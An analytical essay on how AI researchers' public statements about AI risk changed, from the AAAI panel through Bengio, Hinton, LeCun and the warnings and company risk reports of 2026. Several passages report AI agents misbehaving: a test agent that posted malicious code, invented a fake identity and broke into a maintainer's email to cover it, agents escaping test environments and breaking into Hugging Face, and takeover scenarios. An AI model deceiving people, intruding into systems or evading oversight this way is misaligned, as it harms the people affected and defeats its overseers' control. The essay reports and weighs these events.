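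The AAAI panel's call for verification research more plausibly had a good effect. It gave Russell and colleagues a respectable precedent to cite when critics were calling their concerns "anti-AI", and Horvitz traced Stanford's One Hundred Year Study back to the panel. But it is hard to find any research on loss of control that resulted directly from the panel's advice. Five years after the panel's report, nearly all the money spent on AI safety was still going to FHI and MIRI, which had both concluded independently of the panel that the subject was important.

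Concern about the public's reaction has sometimes been a reason to do safety research. Russell and colleagues quoted a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who later polled the AAAI Fellows, warned that "society will reject autonomous agents" without credible means of making them safe. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* likewise presents alignment research, which the government has helped fund, as a way of building public trust.

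### The strength of each claim

| Alleged effect | Evidence | Best rival explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance kept researchers away from loss of control before 2015 | Open Philanthropy found that the field gave them little incentive to engage; the subject seemed more legitimate after the 2015 grants | They had no capable systems to study and few methods they could test | Weak to moderate |
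| Reassurance discouraged funders | No known refusal cites it; the main funder looked for good arguments against preparing and was not convinced | Funders doubted that early work could be useful | Very weak |
| The 2015 letter and grants brought in researchers and government money | Almost 300 applications; an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the letter | Any new source of money attracts applicants, and some relabelled existing work | Moderate, and fairly strong for the NSF |
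| Safety research took off because reassurance lost its standing in 2023 | The share of conference papers rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in a year | Researchers could now experiment on capable language models | Weak |
| Reassurance protected AI's own funding | NSF funding grew steadily | AI was useful, and companies kept growing after their own leaders warned of extinction | Very weak |
| The AAAI panel's call for verification research helped AI safety | Russell and colleagues cited it as a precedent, and the One Hundred Year Study grew out of the panel | They could have written the same agenda without it | Moderate for respectability, weak for research |
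| The wish for public trust led to safety research | The British government gives trust as a reason for its support | Governments also had reasons of national security | Weak to moderate |

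## Effects on safety culture, and the researchers who changed their minds

Safety culture means the shared habits of a field or organisation in raising, discussing and acting on hazards. When AI researchers told the public that fear of AI came from films, their colleagues and students heard it too, and may have concluded that serious scientists didn't worry about AI's dangers. Researchers who never mention a hazard are unlikely to ask for money to study it, so the misperception claim could have discouraged safety research before funders saw any proposals.

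### How a worry can go unspoken

Researchers can end up keeping a concern to themselves even when nobody threatens them. Suppose people in a field associate the concern with films and cranks. A researcher who shares it keeps quiet because she might look foolish if she spoke up. Her colleagues hear nothing and assume she agrees with them. The next person with the same worry thinks he is alone and has even more reason to keep quiet.

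Researchers' public statements can differ widely from their private opinions. In a hypothetical department of ten researchers, eight privately worry about losing control of AI. The boldest will say so once one other person has, the next once two others have, and so on up to the eighth. Nobody goes first, so a new student hears no worries. Then a famous professor with nothing to lose joins the department and says he is worried. This prompts the boldest to speak, then the next, and by the end of term all eight have spoken. None of them has changed their mind, though an observer might think they all had.

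If something like this happened in AI, public warnings could have multiplied without much change in private opinion. Grace's surveys fit that prediction. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while warnings from eminent researchers went from rare to common in the spring of 2023. But the surveys don't show that fear kept anyone quiet, since many people who put the probability at 5% simply don't want to speak publicly about it.

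### What researchers remember

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers". He believes this delayed public discussion of the risk by years.

Krueger also gave them a different explanation. He was already worried when he went to Montreal to study, and he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be, but he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". If so, they weren't hiding their opinions about the risk, because they hadn't formed any. Open Philanthropy likewise got the impression in 2016 that most of the 25 researchers it spoke to hadn't spent much time on AI risk. Both explanations could be true, since students may not think much about a subject their professors find embarrassing. But Krueger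 named nobody who had lost a job over it, and he became a professor himself after raising the subject, by his own account, at every chance for more than a decade.

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell accused colleagues of denial, because people who had spent their careers trying to build human-level AI answered warnings about it by saying that it couldn't be done. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. He thought they were being defensive and took warnings about AI as attacks on it.

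In a 2015 *Popular Science* article, LeCun suggested that human-level AI might be hopeless, which is an example of what Russell meant. But Russell was a party to the argument, and "denial" is a guess about his opponents' motives. A researcher who sincerely thought human-level AI was remote would have said the same thing. Russell's own career doesn't settle much either, because he had already co-written the field's leading textbook when he began issuing warnings and could risk looking foolish.

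Some critics think that people who work on AI safety, at least, now face pressure in the opposite direction. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and fuse members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. A student might, for example, discover the subject on a forum, take career advice from people she met there, win a prize they judged and then get a job paid for by the same donors. If she later came to think the risk was small, she would have few reasons to say so publicly.

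That study describes a culture and doesn't count the doubters who kept quiet, so it is no better evidence of silence than Krueger's testimony. But now that donors give so much to AI safety, a sceptic in the field may have as much to lose as a worried researcher did in 2012.

AI company employees describe a pressure that has little to do with films. Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded video testimonials from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said the laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more siloed and harder to influence. Palisade presumably chose people who shared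 its concerns. Most companies celebrate the people who build their products, and researchers can still speak freely when they get less recognition.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's change of mind is the best documented. In 2015 he complained of fear-mongering, but within months of ChatGPT's release he thought that machines as capable as people could be years away instead of many decades. In the spring of 2023 he signed both the letter in favor of a pause and the statement on extinction.

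In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, he wondered why neither he nor Hinton had thought about the danger earlier. He attributed this to psychology, saying that it is hard on the ego to consider that your life's work might harm humanity, and that he hadn't wanted to think about it much. He returned to this in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where he described himself as having been "a huge proponent of the benefits of AI" who thought scientific advances should always be positive. He said this was obviously untrue of other sciences, but academics found it very hard to accept. He thought love for his children had forced him to go against his previous beliefs.

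ChatGPT was new evidence about how soon capable machines might arrive, but it could do so little on its own that it was not much evidence about whether a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off. The argument that it would was the same in 2023 as in 2015, and at least one of the students who came to Montreal to work with Bengio already believed it. By his own account, then, Bengio had avoided the argument rather than considered and rejected it, until a machine he could talk to made avoiding it difficult.

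Bengio's account gives only indirect support to the idea that stigma silenced people. He mentions pride and optimism but not a fear of ridicule, and he had less to fear from it than almost anyone in AI. But the optimism matters, because someone who believes that scientific advances are always good will tend to assume that people who fear one have misunderstood it. His love for his children is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

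Bengio then changed what he worked on. He has led the International AI Safety Report. After the British summit of November 2023, 30 countries set up a panel for the report, modelled on the one that summarises climate science. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI". It would explain and predict things without having goals of its own, so it should have no reason to resist being switched off. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would be as useful as the agents companies are selling.

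### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did.

Hinton's main reason was a comparison between computers and brains. Many copies of one neural network can run on different machines, learn from different data, and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. If 1,000 copies each learn from a different book, every copy can end up with what was learned from all 1,000. People have to pool their knowledge by talking. By Hinton's rough figures, a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion connections can exchange something like a trillion numbers at a time.

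Copying was just as easy in 2013, but Hinton's new evidence came from large language models, which knew far more than any person while having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. For years he had assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like brains. He now suspected that computers already had the better way of learning.

Hinton was already familiar with the case for worrying about control in 2015, when the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian interviewed him for a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom. He said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026, at the Toronto lectures named after him, he said there were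 "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. By then he had revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, but his view of the control problem had hardly changed.

Field also reports that Hinton told the Toronto audience that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. In 2015 he had sounded much gloomier. People often misremember their earlier opinions, so what a researcher said at the time is better evidence of his views then than what he recalls after changing his mind.

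Since leaving Google, Hinton has won a Nobel Prize and spent much of his time warning people about AI, on television and alongside Senator Bernie Sanders. The University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* quotes him saying that "the public must understand the dangers" so that they can pressure politicians. The 2009 AAAI panel also wanted scientists to educate the public, but it expected this to make people calmer.

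### The statement of May 2023

Krueger had the idea for the one-sentence statement in which hundreds of AI researchers called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". In a short preface, the organisers wrote that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. In the invented department, each of the eight worried researchers knows of only one worried person. From a list of names, each would learn about the other seven without anyone having to go first. The organisers thus believed people were keeping quiet, and designed the statement to fix that.

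The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures, because a longer letter would have given readers more to object to. It was a single sentence with no probability, date or remedy, so Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could sign it without promising to do anything differently at OpenAI or Anthropic. Kaste's radio report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* treats their signatures as part of a "strange mix of optimism and fatalism" that has long existed in AI.

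The disadvantage is that a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believed, since people could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The list is good evidence that hundreds of experts were willing to be seen as worried, which few of them had been in 2015.

### The researchers who did not change their minds

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who did not sign. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He no longer suggests that human-level AI may be hopeless, but he thinks large language models will never reach it, because text contains too little of what people know. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company building AI that learns how the physical world works.

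He has supported this with a calculation. In 2024 the largest language models learned from about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words), at roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the two optic nerves carry about 2 × 10⁷ bytes a second:

text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data, which may help explain why a program that passes law exams can't load a dishwasher. But bytes are a poor measure of learning, since much of what a small child sees is repetitive. An AI also doesn't need to understand the physical world to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did it entirely through a computer.

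LeCun says that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects Skynet, but it doesn't address Wiener's bottle factory, which had no desire to dominate. LeCun's better answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI, in which the machine plans its actions to complete a task while obeying guardrails it can't override. Someone would still have to write the right guardrails, a difficulty Russell illustrated with the robot vacuum cleaner. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can solve this by trial and error. LeCun expects that they can, as they did with jet engines, while his critics fear that the first serious error might leave no one able to try again.

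Andrew Ng reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion as before. In June 2023 he discussed it with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks. Later that year he ran a small experiment, which he described in his newsletter. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions, pointing out that people cause most of them. GPT-4 never used the command, however he phrased the request, and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

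This was a sensible test because it gave a machine the kind of badly stated goal that Wiener had worried about. GPT-4's response matched what a reasonable person would have meant. But nuclear war is a particularly easy case, since almost everything about it in GPT-4's training data opposed it. The failures of 2026 involved smaller violations by more capable systems that were trying hard to finish a task.

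Ng has also argued that safety is a property of applications, not of technology. In a 2024 letter against a California bill that would have regulated AI models, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Robert Fano had said much the same about knives in the 1960s. The comparison suits a model that only answers questions better than it suits an agent, which, unlike a motor, might try to escape the setting it was put in.

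In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks complained that film plots and many serious arguments about superintelligence add one astonishing machine to an otherwise unchanged world. He expected people to meet a long series of less capable, merely unpleasant machines first, and to adapt to them. Since January 2018 he has also published dated predictions and scored them every New Year, which most people on either side have not done. He predicted that no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would appear before 2048. His caution about robots and self-driving cars has held up well, though software has progressed much faster than machines that move.

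Brooks's argument may be right even if AI is dangerous. The agents that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 look rather like his unpleasant machines, and they did limited damage. Whether people benefit from such a warning depends on how much time they have before the next one and what they do with it.

### The warnings of 2026

Several of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 led research at their companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. The 2023 statement had the same purpose, but its subject was the danger of AI, which senior people in the field could safely talk about by 2026. They found it harder to say that their own company might have to slow down, because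 they feared losing to competitors.

Peter Wildeford, of an AI policy lobbying group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In their comments, signatories mostly gave the speed of progress as their reason for signing. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing what AI systems at Google could do, called the recent pace "a shock".

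Within weeks some of them went further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

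Coxon also described something close to the silence mechanism. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He didn't name them, so nobody can check the claim. By then the heads of these companies had been publicly acknowledging a risk of extinction for three years, so if he is right, they were hiding only how afraid they were.

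Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported him in public. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this for either a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The marketing explanation seems unlikely, because few companies would want investors to hear that they have no plan for controlling what they are trying to build.

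#### Dario Amodei

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his mind about slowing AI development, but not about whether AI was dangerous. He had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and had warned about the risks for years. In an earlier essay, though, he had argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going, and said he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

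On 12 September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a new essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He warned that it might take only six months for rogue agents, working in swarms, to seize control of the internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). He also told CBS News that the "exponential" growth of AI was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

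These are reasons to want a slowdown more, but they don't make other countries more likely to join one. Four days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made Amodei's old argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the companies were exaggerating how much they depended on one another. He told Reuters that if you're doing something very dangerous, you should just slow down.

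#### Paul Christiano

Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He had worried about AI for many years, but had long expected it to progress gradually enough for people to make it safe. In September he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

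In November he opened that year's Hinton Lectures with what he called the most important sentence: there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*. AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

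Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, Christiano gave some numbers to the interviewer in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at nearer 10% than 1%. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, the two figures together imply that superintelligence would lead to one about 30% of the time:

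0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

This calculation is rough, because the first figure assumes that companies carry on at full speed and the 10% doesn't, but it shows where people might disagree. Someone who accepts the 30% but sees only a 1% chance of superintelligence within a year gets a risk of 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. LeCun would dispute both numbers. Christiano's points about goals and control would not have surprised a reader of Wiener. The one-in-three figure was new, but it is a forecast, and experts in this field have forecast badly in both directions.

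Christiano also told the Toronto audience about new evidence of AI behaviour from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done. It created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it broke into a maintainer's email. Christiano was describing a real example of what Wiener could only imagine in 1960, a machine that harmed people in pursuit of a goal they had given it. However, the agent was running in a test, and its makers had removed some of its safeguards.

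He wanted the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms, at least until they could protect their models and research from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A superintelligence that a foreign government could steal would be very hard to slow down, because its makers could no longer decide on their own to stop.

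### Whether practice changed

The companies now write down why they think their models are safe, and let outsiders examine their reasoning. The AAAI panel never published the reasons for its comfort. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered similar risks from agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

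In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models up to July. A commentary on a cybersecurity blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological weapons. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left that out.

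On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

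If the risk is low because the models are limited, it won't stay low as they improve. Two weeks later, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

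The first review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or censored what they wrote. They say it did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Coxon had complained that people at the laboratories sounded calmer in public than in private. Similarly, the public version of this report was more reassuring than the internal one, though Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving things out.

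Anthropic also changed some of its procedures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed that summer's intrusions on poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some tests while they added monitoring. These changes followed real break-ins, so they are weak evidence that speeches or open letters prompted them.

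The pace of development seems to have changed least. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September 2026, the same month their leaders called for a slowdown, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one. In the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction seriously, judged Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

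In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also noted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them; an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit.

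METR got much better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.
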